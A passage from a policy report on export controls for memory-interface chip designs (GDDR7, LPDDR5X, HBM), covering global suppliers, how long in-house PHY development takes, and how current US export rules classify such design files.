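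A customer can hire GUC to design much of its chip, and may then get the interface as part of the finished product without licensing the design files separately. Innosilicon offers similar services. A control on licensing interface designs would miss this arrangement unless it also covered design services.

Chip designers can get LPDDR5X PHY designs from South Korea or Taiwan. OPENEDGES (2023), a Seoul company, announced the tape-out of a 7-nanometre PHY with a top speed of 8,533 megabits per second. Taiwan's InPsytech offers a PHY with the same speed on 7- and 6-nanometre processes, and it works with other companies' controllers through the DFI specification, according to Design & Reuse's *LPDDR5X 7nm/6nm PHY*. Egistec's *DDR and LPDDR Combo PHY* describes another Taiwanese product line that includes LPDDR5X.

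These PHYs are slower than Cadence's, but a designer can easily make up the difference by adding memory chips. Twelve LPDDR5X chips with 32 pins each deliver about 410 gigabytes per second at 8,533 megabits per second per pin, compared with 461 at 9,600 megabits. Two more chips would bring the slower system to 478. This would let the designer avoid American PHYs, though the processor and board would have to be larger.

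Several smaller suppliers have designs for HBM3, the generation before HBM3E. SkyeChip in Malaysia offers a controller and PHY, and a subsidiary of OPENEDGES has tested an HBM3 interface on a 7-nanometre chip. Alphawave, headquartered in London and Toronto, supplies its HBM3 PHY as a finished layout with an optional controller, according to Design & Reuse's *HBM3 PHY*. The German company Siemens also presents Alphawave's complete interface on its website, in *HermesCORE HBM3 Subsystem*.

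The American chip company Qualcomm bought Alphawave for $2.4 billion, according to ITPro's *Qualcomm completes $2.4 billion Alphawave Semi acquisition*. Qualcomm wanted the company for its own expansion into data centers, so it may become less willing to license Alphawave's technology to competitors. For a regulator, this British and Canadian supplier now has an American owner, though its engineers have not necessarily moved.

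### The Chinese suppliers

Innosilicon is the most important Chinese supplier because it advertises current designs in all three families. Its product page describes a GDDR7 PHY that runs at up to 32 gigabits per second per pin and comes as a full layout. In June 2025, the company said its GDDR7 interface was silicon-proven, available for processes from 8 to 3 nanometres, and in volume production at that speed. Its *HBM4/3E Combo PHY & Controller* supports both of the latest HBM generations in one design.

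Innosilicon's claim to have mass-produced GDDR7 is hard to judge because the company does not identify a chip that contains the interface. In its January 2026 announcement, it says it is the only IP company to have mass-produced all three of GDDR6, GDDR6X (a faster variant) and GDDR7. That could be true even if Cadence's GDDR7 customers were also in production. A teardown of a graphics card or accelerator that used Innosilicon's PHY would be much better evidence.

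The company's history makes the claim plausible, though. *芯动科技高性能计算“三件套”IP解决方案行业领先,满足新一代SoC带宽需求*, an Innosilicon document from about 2022, lists AMD, Microsoft, Amazon and Qualcomm among the company's customers, as well as Chinese chip companies such as Rockchip and Allwinner. Innosilicon also makes its own graphics processors, called Fenghua, with its own GDDR6 and LPDDR5X interfaces, so it has experience making whole products as well as licensing designs.

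For a US control aimed at China, the most useful fact to establish is whether Innosilicon has a GDDR7 PHY for SMIC, China's largest foundry. The document from about 2022 lists SMIC and Huali, another Chinese foundry, among the foundries where Innosilicon had taped out and tested designs. The January 2026 announcement names TSMC and Samsung as examples of its foundry partners but does not mention SMIC. SMIC's 7-nanometre process is within the range Innosilicon advertises for GDDR7, but this does not show that a version for SMIC exists.

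Refusing a Cadence licence to a Chinese company that cannot use TSMC or Samsung would achieve very little if Innosilicon has a version of its design ready for SMIC. If Innosilicon has only TSMC and Samsung versions, the company would still have to wait for a new layout. Innosilicon (2025) announced LPDDR5X interfaces for several 28- and 22-nanometre processes, which are much older than those normally used for AI processors, so it has shown that it can adapt designs to very different processes.

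MSquare Technology, a Chinese supplier founded in 2021, offers an HBM3 controller and PHY, together or separately, for a 12-nanometre process. The interface runs at 6.4 gigabits per second per pin. The company says its designs cover five major foundries but does not name them. It has offices in Shanghai, Taipei, Tokyo, San Jose and Sydney, so some of its staff may work in places where the United States or its allies can regulate what they do.

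MSquare also sells the interface as a physical chip. Its ML100 contains a complete HBM3 controller and PHY, with 16 links that follow UCIe, a standard for connecting chips inside one package. A designer who puts the ML100 between the processor and the memory needs only UCIe links on the processor. Controls on design files would not stop this unless they also covered finished chips that contain the interface.

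The other two Chinese suppliers matter less for now. Akrostar, a Shanghai company that started in 2020, has a combined DDR5 and LPDDR5 PHY proven on TSMC's 12-nanometre process. Design & Reuse's *DDR5/DDR4/LPDDR5 Combo PHY IP* lists its speed as 4,800 megabits per second, which is half that of Cadence's LPDDR5X interface. UniVista sells both EDA software and interface designs. Huanqiu's *EDA国产进阶,合见工软以重大技术革新重塑行业格局* (2025) reports that UniVista's designs support advanced Chinese and foreign processes and that several customers have taped out chips with them. However, the designs UniVista launched at the event it covered were for Ethernet and serial links rather than memory.

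### The Entity List

SMIC is on the US Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces most US export controls on chips, maintains the list. In September 2025, BIS added two Chinese companies that it accused of illegally acquiring chipmaking equipment for listed organisations, including SMIC, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 32 to Entity List for Diverting Items to China* (2025).

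SMIC's listing does not extend automatically to every company with a design for its processes. A drafter would need to check separately whether Innosilicon, MSquare, Akrostar and UniVista are listed, using their Chinese and English names and their addresses. These details change often. BIS revised 14 entries under China in December 2024, and its September rule (BIS, 2025) corrected typing errors in 27 entries, 11 of them Chinese.

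Even if one of the four is listed, the listing mainly restricts what that company can obtain. For example, a listing could make American EDA software harder for Innosilicon to get, but would not by itself stop it from selling another Chinese company a PHY it had already designed.

### Suppliers by memory type

The table shows the main suppliers of current designs. "Offered" means the company advertises the design, but there is no clear public evidence of how far along it is. The processes listed are for the PHY only.

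| Memory | Supplier | Home and other known sites | Parts | PHY processes | Furthest stage reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR7 | Cadence | United States; India, Canada | Both | TSMC 5, 4 and 3 nm; Samsung | Proven in silicon on TSMC 3 nm |
| GDDR7 | Rambus | United States | Controller | None | Offered |
| GDDR7 | Innosilicon | China | Both | 8 to 3 nm | Production, according to Innosilicon |
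| LPDDR5X and LPDDR6 | Synopsys | United States | Both | Six generations for LPDDR5X, two for LPDDR6 | Offered |
| LPDDR5X and LPDDR6 | Cadence | United States; India, Canada | Both | TSMC 3 nm for LPDDR5X | LPDDR5X proven in silicon; LPDDR6 taped out |
| LPDDR5X | OPENEDGES | South Korea | Both | 7 nm | Taped out |
| LPDDR5X | InPsytech | Taiwan | PHY | 7 and 6 nm | Offered |
| LPDDR5X and LPDDR6 | Innosilicon | China | Both | 28 and 22 nm for LPDDR5X, and more advanced processes | LPDDR5X in production, according to Innosilicon; LPDDR6 files delivered |
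| HBM3E | Synopsys | United States | Both | Within the range 7 to 2 nm | Offered |
| HBM3E | Cadence | United States; India, Canada | Both | TSMC 5 and 3 nm | Offered |
| HBM3E | GUC | Taiwan | Both | TSMC 3 nm | In customers' products |
| HBM4 | Synopsys | United States | Both | Within the range 7 to 2 nm | Offered |
| HBM4 | Cadence | United States; India, Canada | Both | TSMC 3 and 2 nm | Proven on a test chip |
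| HBM4 | GUC | Taiwan | Both | TSMC 3 nm | Demonstrated in silicon |
| HBM3E and HBM4 | Innosilicon | China | Both | Not stated | Offered |
| HBM4 | Rambus | United States | Controller | None | Offered |

Cadence's HBM3E entries come from Design & Reuse's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM3E) 3 PHY for TSMC N3P* and its N5P counterpart. Both list 8.4 gigabits per second per pin, or about 1,075 gigabytes per second for a stack, which is somewhat slower than the fastest HBM3E but much faster than HBM3.

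### Market size and shares

The market for interface designs is small. It was worth $2.5 billion in 2025, ten times as much as in 2009, according to Nenni (2026) in *SemiWiki Acquires IPnest!*. That figure covers designs for USB, Ethernet and many other connections as well as memory. The market researcher IPnest expects the total to reach $5.4 billion in 2029, with memory interfaces growing by about 17% a year, according to Esteve (2025) in *AI Booming is Fueling Interface IP 23.5% YoY Growth*.

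According to Esteve (2025), in *Design IP Market Increased by All-time-high*, Synopsys had more than 55% of the interface market in 2024, and Cadence and Alphawave had about 15% each, for a combined share of roughly 85%. These three companies and Arm were also the four largest vendors of all design IP, a market worth $8.5 billion that year.

SemiWiki's *The AI wave drives new changes in the semiconductor IP industry* cites an IPnest figure for memory interfaces alone, which gives Synopsys 58% of the market for DDR memory controllers. Esteve includes HBM in "DDR" here. The figure is almost no use for assessing GDDR7 suppliers because Synopsys has no GDDR7 product, so a drafter who relied on it would focus on the wrong company.

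Revenue shares also leave out some of a customer's alternatives. They do not count interfaces that chip companies design for their own use, and a Chinese supplier with low sales may still have a working design. The data are also uncertain because, according to Esteve, many vendors keep their detailed results secret. For a control, counting the suppliers with a working PHY for each memory type and manufacturing process is more useful than adding up their sales.

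### Where suppliers are few enough to control

GDDR7 comes closest to having a chokepoint because only two companies appear to license its PHY, Cadence in the United States and Innosilicon in China. An agreement between the two countries could cover both. A US rule alone could control Cadence's PHY and Rambus's controller, but Innosilicon could still supply customers in China and perhaps elsewhere. The rule's effect on China would then depend mainly on whether Innosilicon's PHY works on a process that Chinese designers can use.

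LPDDR5X has no such chokepoint. Designers can get PHYs from the United States, South Korea, Taiwan and China, and the large market for phone chips gives suppliers a reason to keep developing them. According to HotHardware, the Chinese processor companies Zhaoxin, Hygon and Loongson increasingly need a domestic source of advanced interfaces. Each restriction on foreign suppliers would bring more of this business to Innosilicon. Since LPDDR5X can replace GDDR7 in a modest accelerator, the larger choice of LPDDR5X suppliers also weakens any control on GDDR7.

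The few suppliers of HBM4 PHYs are spread across the United States, Taiwan and China. Joint US and Taiwanese controls could cover Synopsys, Cadence and GUC, which would leave Innosilicon as the main alternative. The memory itself is a stronger chokepoint, with only three large suppliers outside China. Restricting HBM stacks also makes it harder to develop a PHY, because a Chinese supplier can design an HBM4 PHY without a stack but needs real stacks to prove that it works. In a press release reposted by TechPowerUp, OPENEDGES said that few vendors had demonstrated an HBM3 interface because memory samples and places on test production runs were scarce.

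## Whether a chip designer can do without a licensed design

If foreign suppliers stopped licensing memory interfaces to a company, the damage would depend mainly on whether the company had engineers who could design a PHY. A large company with its own interface team would lose little or no time. An established Chinese designer would probably lose about a year, though the delay could be anywhere from three months to two and a half years, and it could sell slower chips in the meantime. A start-up would face the same technical problem but might run out of money before solving it.

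These estimates are rough because companies rarely publish how long a PHY took to develop or how many people worked on it. They are based on figures for whole chips, public results from one test chip, and assumptions stated below.

### Large companies

NVIDIA clearly has an interface team, since it designs the controller, base die and processor link for its NVHBM memory. The evidence on other large companies is weaker. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) reports that companies that design and manufacture their own chips, as Intel does, develop some of their own IP and pay less for licences. These companies spend $40,000 to $80,000 a year per engineer on design tools and IP, compared with $80,000 to $150,000 at fabless companies. But Intel was also Synopsys's largest customer for two decades and paid it $772 million in fiscal 2024. That sum includes design tools, so it doesn't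 show whether Intel buys memory PHYs.

Apple employs more than 8,000 chip designers, more than enough to staff an interface team, but that does not prove it has one. AMD appears in Innosilicon's customer list from about 2022, so it has probably bought at least one design from outside. The evidence on Huawei is only indirect. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, yet it still makes AI chips with HBM. Unless it has evaded the rules, it must be using its own interface designs, designs it licensed before the listing, or designs from a supplier that US rules do not reach.

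Some very large companies rely on design houses for much of this work. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each run several chip projects, and design houses such as Broadcom and Marvell hold licences for chip design software (EDA) on behalf of clients like these. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Broadcom's custom chip group spends $200 million to $500 million a year on design tools, IP licences and emulation hardware (machines that imitate a chip before it exists). A control on licences could therefore affect some of the largest buyers of AI chips through the design houses they hire.

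A control on licensed memory controller and PHY designs would not affect the ones NVIDIA designs itself. This hardly matters for a US export rule aimed at China, but it is a serious gap for a treaty, because NVIDIA sells more AI chips than anyone else. A treaty would also have to cover interfaces that companies design for their own use, for which there is no outside supplier that could refuse a license.

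### Established Chinese designers

Moore Threads, a Beijing company founded in 2020, makes graphics processors for AI and gaming. It has relied on bought IP but is replacing some of it. According to its listing prospectus (摩尔线程, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*, 2025), it spent 126 million yuan on intangible assets, mainly IP licences, in 2022 and 163 million in 2023. In October 2023 the United States added it to the Entity List, which restricted its access to IP and design tools containing US technology. In 2024 these purchases fell by 78%, to 36 million yuan.

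The fall does not prove that the listing worked, because companies tend to buy licences in batches when they start a new chip, and purchases recovered to 62 million yuan in the first half of 2025. Moore Threads identifies most of its suppliers only by code letters, so outsiders cannot tell who sold it the licences or how many were for memory interfaces.

Moore Threads says that it responded to the listing with Chinese substitutes and its own designs. The IP it planned to work on in 2025 includes a cache, a link between chips and a block called DDRC, which is probably a DDR memory controller. The list does not include a PHY. The company's description of what its more than 900 research staff do covers architecture, digital design, physical design, verification and packaging, but does not mention analogue circuits. Both lists may be incomplete, but they suggest that Moore Threads is developing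 its own controller and gets its PHYs from someone else.

At the end of June 2025, Moore Threads owed its IP suppliers 3.4 million yuan in royalties, slightly more than at the end of 2023, so its products probably still contain licensed blocks. Its IP licences last three to five years, so those it bought in 2022 and 2023 would expire between 2025 and 2028. A cut-off may have its full effect only when a company needs new licences for its next generation of chips.

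MetaX, a Shanghai competitor, had sold more than 25,000 graphics processors by March 2025. Its draft prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), describes its main AI chip as based entirely on its own "GPU IP", which normally means the processor's computing cores. A company can design every core and still license the PHY at the edge of the chip, so this description does not show whether MetaX could do without a supplier.

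Kundojjala and colleagues report that, according to Synopsys's management, Chinese companies it cannot sell to usually turn to local suppliers of EDA software or IP. Synopsys's revenue from China fell by 22% in fiscal 2025, excluding Ansys, a software company it had just bought. Reinsch and Junusova nevertheless see Chinese efforts to replace American design tools and IP as less of a threat to US economic security than worker shortages and weak enforcement of export controls. If they are right, the US government could accept that a control would lead to some substitution, but it would still need to know how much delay the control would cause.

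### Developing a PHY in-house

A company without a supplier would first have to write a specification. Its engineers would choose the memory type, data rate, foundry process and package, and decide how much timing error to allow in the processor, the wires and the memory. For HBM, these choices depend heavily on one another. OPENEDGES describes tens of thousands of microscopic solder bumps that connect the processor to the interposer. Moving the bumps changes the PHY layout and the interposer wiring, so the team has to plan the chip, interposer and package together.

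EDA software generates most of a digital layout automatically, but engineers draw much of a PHY's analogue circuitry by hand. Design & Reuse's *HBM3 PHY IP at 7nm*, a catalogue entry that appears to be for the OPENEDGES design, describes a full custom design that corrects slow drifts in impedance and clock timing without interrupting data transfer. Each circuit has to work at many combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature. Designers checked five to seven of these combinations on a 28-nanometre process but have to check 20 to 30 or more at 3 nanometres, according to Kundojjala and colleagues.

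Engineers learn much of the skill by working on earlier chips, including which layouts keep two transistors closely matched and which let noise leak from one circuit into another. A new team can hire people with this experience, but few engineers have taken a GDDR7 or HBM PHY to production.

A careful team then puts the PHY on a small test chip. A full set of masks, the stencils used to print a chip, costs about $40 million on the most advanced processes. Teams avoid most of this cost by joining a "shuttle", a production run in which several customers share one set of masks. The foundry decides how much room each customer gets and when shuttles run, and a team that misses one may wait months for the next.

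When the chip comes back, the team connects it to real memory and measures it. The Six Semiconductor, a subsidiary of OPENEDGES, had its 7-nanometre HBM3 test chip running at 6.4 gigabits per second per pin, the full speed of the original HBM3 standard, within the first month. Further tuning raised the speed to 7.2, which would increase the bandwidth of one stack from 819 to 922 gigabytes per second. These results come from the company's own announcement, which covers only the last part of the project and does not include the design time. But they show that an experienced team can finish the measurements quickly if the circuit is sound.

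OPENEDGES found that places on shuttles (shared production runs for test chips) and HBM3 samples were both scarce, and US export restrictions make the samples even harder for a Chinese team to get. GDDR7 and LPDDR5X chips are much easier to buy, so making and testing a trial chip would delay an HBM project more than one using GDDR7 or LPDDR5X.

If the measurements show a fault that new settings cannot fix, the team has to correct the circuit and manufacture it again. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a second attempt at a complete chip on a leading process costs $50 million to $100 million and causes a delay of 6 to 12 months. Repeating a test chip on a shuttle costs far less, but the team still has to wait for the foundry.

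Finally, the company has to adapt the PHY every time it moves to a new manufacturing process. Even Synopsys, the largest supplier, did not have IP ready for Intel's 18A process when customers began designing for it, and Cadence won some of the early business. A licensor can spread the cost of each new version over many customers, which is one reason companies that could design a PHY often prefer to buy one.

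### Time and cost

The table gives time estimates for each step up to a working PHY. The measurement times are based on the OPENEDGES result, and the correction times on figures from Kundojjala and colleagues. The design times are assumptions, guided by their estimate that a whole advanced chip takes 12 to 24 months from first code to tape-out. A PHY is much smaller than a whole chip, but more of the design work is manual.

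| Step | Team with an earlier PHY to build on | New team |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1–2 months | 2–4 months |
| Circuit design, layout and simulation | 5–9 months | 10–18 months |
| Manufacture and packaging of a test chip | 4–6 months | 4–6 months |
| Measurement with real memory | 1–2 months | 2–4 months |
| Correction and second test chip | 0–6 months | 6–12 months |
| Total | 11–25 months | 24–44 months |

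Innosilicon's GDDR7 interface provides a rough check on the figures for an experienced team. JEDEC published the GDDR7 standard in March 2024, and by June 2025, 15 months later, Innosilicon said its interface was in volume production. The work may have started before March 2024, because JEDEC's members see drafts of a standard before it is published.

A PHY team is a modest expense for an established company. Moore Threads spent 1.36 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, or about 1.5 million yuan for each of its 900 or so research staff, including tools and test production. At that rate, a team of 50 would cost 75 million yuan a year, or 150 to 275 million yuan ($22 million to $41 million) for 24 to 44 months of work. Moore Threads raised a net 7.6 billion yuan from its share sale in November 2025, so time and experience would limit it more than money.

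The same team could be larger than the entire staff of a start-up. Design tools and IP alone would cost $4 million to $7.5 million a year for 50 engineers at the rates fabless companies pay, and the start-up would have nothing to sell until the PHY worked. It would probably hire a design house instead, or buy the interface as a separate chip, such as MSquare's ML100. If a control also covered both options, many start-ups would have to do without fast memory or close.

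### How a late PHY delays the finished chip

A company can work on the rest of its chip while its PHY team designs the PHY, so the chip is delayed by less time than the PHY takes. Suppose a chip needs 18 months from first code to tape-out, with the last five spent on final layout. The PHY has to be ready when final layout starts, at month 13. If the PHY takes P months, the chip is delayed by P − 13 months, or not at all if P is less than 13.

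Given the totals above, an experienced team would delay the chip by 0 to 12 months, and a new team by 11 to 31 months.

A company in a hurry could skip the test chip and put an untested PHY straight into its product. This would save a new team the 6 to 10 months it takes to manufacture and measure a test chip. But if the PHY failed, the company would have to remake the whole chip, which would cost $50 million to $100 million and take another 6 to 12 months. If a new team's first PHY has a 75% chance of failing, the average delay is 4.5 to 9 months, almost as much as the time saved. Skipping the test chip makes more sense for an experienced team, or for a company whose government will cover the cost of a failure.

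### Older and slower interfaces

While it waits for a new PHY, a company can sell chips with an older interface. For example, a graphics card with a 512-bit memory connection (512 data pins) has a bandwidth of 512 × 32 ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes per second with GDDR7 at 32 gigabits per second per pin. With GDDR6 at 16 gigabits per second per pin, it has half that, or 1,024 gigabytes per second.

If the card runs a language model with 16 billion one-byte weights, it has to read all 16 gigabytes for every token. A single user therefore gets at most 2,048 ÷ 16 = 128 tokens a second with GDDR7, and 64 with GDDR6.

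Serving more users does not close the gap. If each memory chip holds 2 gigabytes, the card has 32 gigabytes. The weights fill half of it, and 32 conversations, each with half a gigabyte of stored data, fill the rest. To give every user one more token, the card reads the full 32 gigabytes, which it can do 64 times a second with GDDR7 and 32 times with GDDR6. Its total output is 2,048 tokens a second with GDDR7 and 1,024 with GDDR6.

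Slower memory delays the card much less when it processes a user's prompt than when it generates an answer, because it can process many prompt tokens each time it reads the weights. If the card performs 200 trillion operations a second and each token takes two operations per weight, or 32 billion in total, a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes 0.16 seconds with either memory. For a single user, an answer of 500 tokens takes 3.9 seconds with GDDR7 and 7.8 with GDDR6, so the whole request takes about 4.1 seconds with GDDR7 and 8 with GDDR6.

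A data center owner could make up for the slower memory by buying twice as many cards. Running AI models would then be much more expensive but still possible, and training would be affected less.

Falling back to GDDR6 at 16 gigabits is also close to the worst case. The table compares it with other options for the same card and model.

| Memory and data rate per pin | Bandwidth with 512 pins | Tokens per second for one user | 32-pin chips needed for about 2,048 GB/s |
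|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR7, 32 Gbps | 2,048 GB/s | 128 | 16 |
| GDDR7, 24 Gbps | 1,536 GB/s | 96 | 22 |
| GDDR6X, 21 Gbps | 1,344 GB/s | 84 | 25 |
| GDDR6, 16 Gbps | 1,024 GB/s | 64 | 32 |
| LPDDR5X, 8.5 Gbps | 546 GB/s | 34 | 60 |

A Chinese company would not have to develop the GDDR6X option itself. Design & Reuse's *打破内存墙!芯动科技发布全球首个GDDR6X显存技术* (2022), a company announcement, describes an Innosilicon interface that works with both GDDR6 and GDDR6X at up to 21 gigabits per second. Innosilicon said the interface was already in mass production on several processes, and used it in its own Fenghua 1 graphics processor. The highest speed probably requires GDDR6X chips from the American company Micron, which worked with Innosilicon on the design. A control on memory chips could therefore reduce this speed, but the South Korean makers also supply ordinary GDDR6.

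A slower version of GDDR7 may be the most realistic goal for a new team. At 24 gigabits per second, each symbol lasts 62.5 picoseconds instead of 46.9, which gives the receiver a third more time to read it. The card would lose a quarter of its bandwidth, but the company could raise the speed in a later version.

Adding more pins can make up for slower pins, but only to a point. A GDDR6 card would need 32 memory chips to match the GDDR7 card, and fitting them all around one processor would be difficult. The company could use two smaller processors with 16 memory chips each, but the processors would have to exchange data whenever they worked on the same model.

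### Reusing or copying a design

A company that already has a licensed PHY may be able to reuse it. This is the quickest solution if the contract allows it and the new chip uses the same manufacturing process, because the layout already works. But many export controls cut off the factory as well as the design, so the company may have a working layout for a factory that no longer accepts its orders. After Moore Threads was added to the Entity List, some suppliers stopped working with it. It wrote off the manufacturing equipment it kept at their sites and lost 45 million yuan in advance payments to foreign suppliers who could no longer deliver.

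Copying a stolen layout drawn for TSMC's process might save a Chinese team months of design, but the team would still have to redraw it for SMIC's process, then build and measure a test chip.

Copying has become riskier under Chinese law too. In August, Shilov (2026) reported in *China cracks down on copycat chip designs with new regulations and penalties* that new Chinese guidelines require originality and independent development. In principle, a Chinese licensor like Innosilicon could use these rules against a domestic competitor that copied its PHY. An American supplier might find it harder to get help from Chinese authorities, especially if its own government had forbidden it to sell the design in China. The rules therefore probably do more to discourage copying among Chinese companies than to reinforce a US export control. Enforcement would also depend on whether outsiders could detect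 a copied layout.

### How far AI shortens the work

AI already helps with the digital side of chip design. Cerebrus, Cadence's AI tool for digital layout, had contributed to more than 1,000 tape-outs by early 2025, up from 180 two years earlier, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. MediaTek used it to reduce a chip's area by 5% and its power use by more than 6%, and one Samsung design center reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A memory controller should benefit especially, because its design is code that an AI model can write, test in simulation and correct without waiting for a factory to make the chip.

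Analogue design is further behind, but suppliers are working on it. In 2025 Siemens launched Solido AI for custom and analogue circuits, along with a tool that groups layout errors and halves the time engineers need to fix them. Kundojjala and colleagues doubt that better algorithms alone could replace Virtuoso, Cadence's analogue design program, because it reflects four decades of feedback from engineers. That is a good reason to doubt that a new program could compete with Virtuoso, but it applies less to an AI model that works inside such a program and learns from a company's past designs.

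On 30 September 2026, Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to develop GPT-Synopsys, a specialised model for chip design. The companies want it to automate much of the design process and shorten development considerably. Ravi Subramanian, Synopsys's chief product management officer, said that the pace of AI now requires companies to complete a chip design in less than a year, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia. His remark describes what customers need and is not evidence that the tools can already do it.

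Subramanian also said Synopsys was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI labs to build similar tools for the Chinese market. This could weaken a control on interface designs, because Synopsys might have to refuse a Chinese company a PHY licence while selling it software that helped it design its own PHY. A government that restricted the designs would have to decide whether to restrict these tools as well, though Chinese labs could develop such tools without Synopsys.

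Even very good AI would not remove the delay, because the foundry still has to make the test chip and the team still has to measure it. In the estimates above, a new team spends 10 to 18 months on design and simulation. If AI halved this, the total would fall from 24–44 months to 19–35. If AI made design and simulation ten times faster, the total would still be 15 to 28 months. AI could also save 6 to 12 months by preventing mistakes, because a PHY that worked the first time would not need a second test chip.

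AI would also speed up design of the rest of the chip. If a company could finish the other parts in 12 months, including three for the final layout, it would need the PHY by month 9 instead of month 13. If AI also halved the time a new team needed to design the PHY, waiting for it would delay the chip by 10 to 26 months, compared with 11 to 31 without AI. The company would release its chip sooner than it could today, but it would still be almost as far behind a competitor with a licence.

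### The likely delay

The estimates below are for a company that wants the newest standard and loses its licence at the start of a chip project. A project that already has its PHY could continue without much delay unless the government also banned the use of existing copies.

| Company's situation | Delay to the finished chip |
|---|---|
| It has its own team and a recent PHY | 0–12 months, and often none |
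| It can license a Chinese PHY, which may need adapting to its process | 3–12 months |
| It has to build a new team | 11–31 months |

An established Chinese designer could be in either of the last two situations. If it has a 60% chance of finding a suitable Chinese PHY, the midpoints of the two ranges give an average delay of 0.6 × 7.5 + 0.4 × 21, or about 13 months. At 90% the average falls to about 9 months, and at 20% it rises to 18. The estimate therefore depends more on whether Innosilicon has a PHY ready for SMIC's processes than on how quickly anyone can design a new one. The delay would probably be near the bottom of the range for LPDDR5X, which has many suppliers, but could be near the top for HBM, because the team would also need scarce memory samples.

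## What existing export rules on chip design already cover

US law already restricts some licensing of memory interface designs. An American supplier needs government permission to provide a design if it is for an advanced processor that a factory in China will make, or if the recipient is on the Entity List. The supplier usually needs no permission to license the same design to an unlisted Chinese company whose chips TSMC makes in Taiwan. A new control would mainly affect such companies, and perhaps suppliers outside the United States.

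The restrictions are part of BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, the 12 August 2026 version of the EAR has no entry for memory controller or PHY designs, so suppliers have to find a general entry that fits. Suppose an American supplier wants to license two files to a Chinese company that is on no restricted list. One file is the layout of a GDDR7 PHY in GDSII format, and the other is the hardware description code for a matching controller.

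### Technology or software?

The EAR apply to all items of US origin, wherever they are, including both files. They do not apply to published information such as the JEDEC standards. In a webinar held by the ESD Alliance (2026), the trade group for design software companies, lawyers explained that giving someone abroad access to a shared drive is an export. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States also counts, unless the employee is a permanent resident. A strict control on interface designs could therefore require a supplier to get licences for some of its own engineers.

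The regulations treat technology and software separately. Technology is the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, and lawyers give computer-aided design files as one example. Software is a collection of programs. A PHY layout is a set of shapes for a foundry to print, so it is technology. The controller code is harder to classify because it looks like a program and engineers run it in simulations, but its purpose is to describe a circuit, so it is probably technology too. The firmware that performs link training is software because a processor inside the PHY runs it.

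Whether a design is classified as technology or software usually makes little difference, because most electronics entries come in pairs. In an ECCN such as 3E991, the 3 stands for electronics and the E for technology. The matching software entry is 3D991, and the chips themselves are in 3A991.

### The entry that probably fits

The entry that covers a design depends on the chip it is for. Most ordinary processors are in 3A991, which includes any microprocessor with a clock faster than 25 megahertz unless a stricter entry applies. The PHY layout and controller code for such a chip are therefore probably in 3E991, and the training firmware in 3D991. Both entries require licences only for anti-terrorism reasons, so exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea need a licence but ordinary exports to China do not.

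The stricter alternative is 3E001, which includes technology for the AI chips in entry 3A090 and requires a licence for exports to China. But 3E001 applies only to "required" technology, which the EAR define as the part peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. For AI chips, the main measure of performance is "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is the main threshold in 3A090.

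This score does not include memory bandwidth. Replacing a chip's GDDR6 interface with GDDR7 could double its bandwidth without changing the score, so a supplier can argue that the PHY is not the reason the chip is controlled.

The memory interface does affect a second measure, performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A larger interface lowers the density, which is the opposite of what a regulator would want. For example, a data-center chip with a score of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 6.0, just above the threshold of 5.92 for the strictest category. Adding 20 square millimetres of memory interface would make the chip more useful for running AI models, but it would also lower the density to 5.7 and move the chip to a less strict category.

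BIS could still decide that 3E001 covers a PHY customised for one AI chip, and a supplier in doubt would need to ask for a ruling. 3E001 much more clearly covers the complete layout of an AI chip, because the layout includes the arithmetic circuits. A design house that delivers a whole AI chip design to a Chinese customer therefore probably needs a licence, while a company that sells only the PHY for the same chip may not.

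Entry 3E002 covers the designs of certain processor cores, but memory interfaces fall outside it because they have no arithmetic unit. A controller that encrypts data may fall under separate encryption controls, although the supplier could offer a version without encryption.

### Controls on the tools

Several entries with similar descriptions control the programs or processes that engineers use, and not the designs they produce.

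| Entry | What it covers | Relevance to interface designs |
|---|---|---|
| 3D006 | Software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors | Affects teams designing a PHY for the newest processes |
| 3D992 | Software for planning several chips and their package together | Affects teams designing an HBM interface |
| 3D993 | Software for designing chips that need multipatterning | Affects teams using advanced processes without the newest lithography machines |
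| 3D907 | Software that reconstructs a layout from microscope images | Makes it harder to copy a PHY from a finished chip |
| 3E905 | Factory process technology for gate-all-around transistors | Excludes layouts in GDSII format |

Entry 3D006 controls software that turns hardware code into a GDSII layout for chips with gate-all-around transistors, or that improves those chips' power use or timing. TSMC's 2-nanometre process uses this type of transistor. A PHY layout is the output of this software, so 3D006 does not apply to it. The note on 3E905 explicitly excludes chip designs such as GDSII layouts, along with the tools and technology for producing them. The exclusion applies only to that entry, but it shows that BIS considered layout files and chose to leave them out.

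These tool controls still add to the delay for a company that has to design its own PHY. An HBM team needs joint planning software of the kind 3D992 covers, which requires a licence for China, while a GDDR7 or LPDDR5X team can do without it. Engineers moving a PHY to a new process also need the foundry's process design kit, a package of rules and components that 3E001 and 3E905 generally do not control.

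### The control on HBM chips

In December 2024, BIS (2024) added controls on HBM, now in entry 3A090.c. They apply to memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of package or stack area. An HBM3E stack with 1,200 gigabytes per second would have to cover at least 600 square millimetres to avoid the control, several times its actual size. A GDDR7 chip with 128 gigabytes per second would be controlled only if its package were smaller than 64 square millimetres, and real GDDR7 packages are more than twice that size. LPDDR5X packages are even further below the threshold.

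CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* gives a threshold of 3.3 instead of 2. The figures are compatible because a licence exception allows some sales of older HBM that falls between them. CSIS says the supplier must sell this memory directly to the final user, who must not use it for AI.

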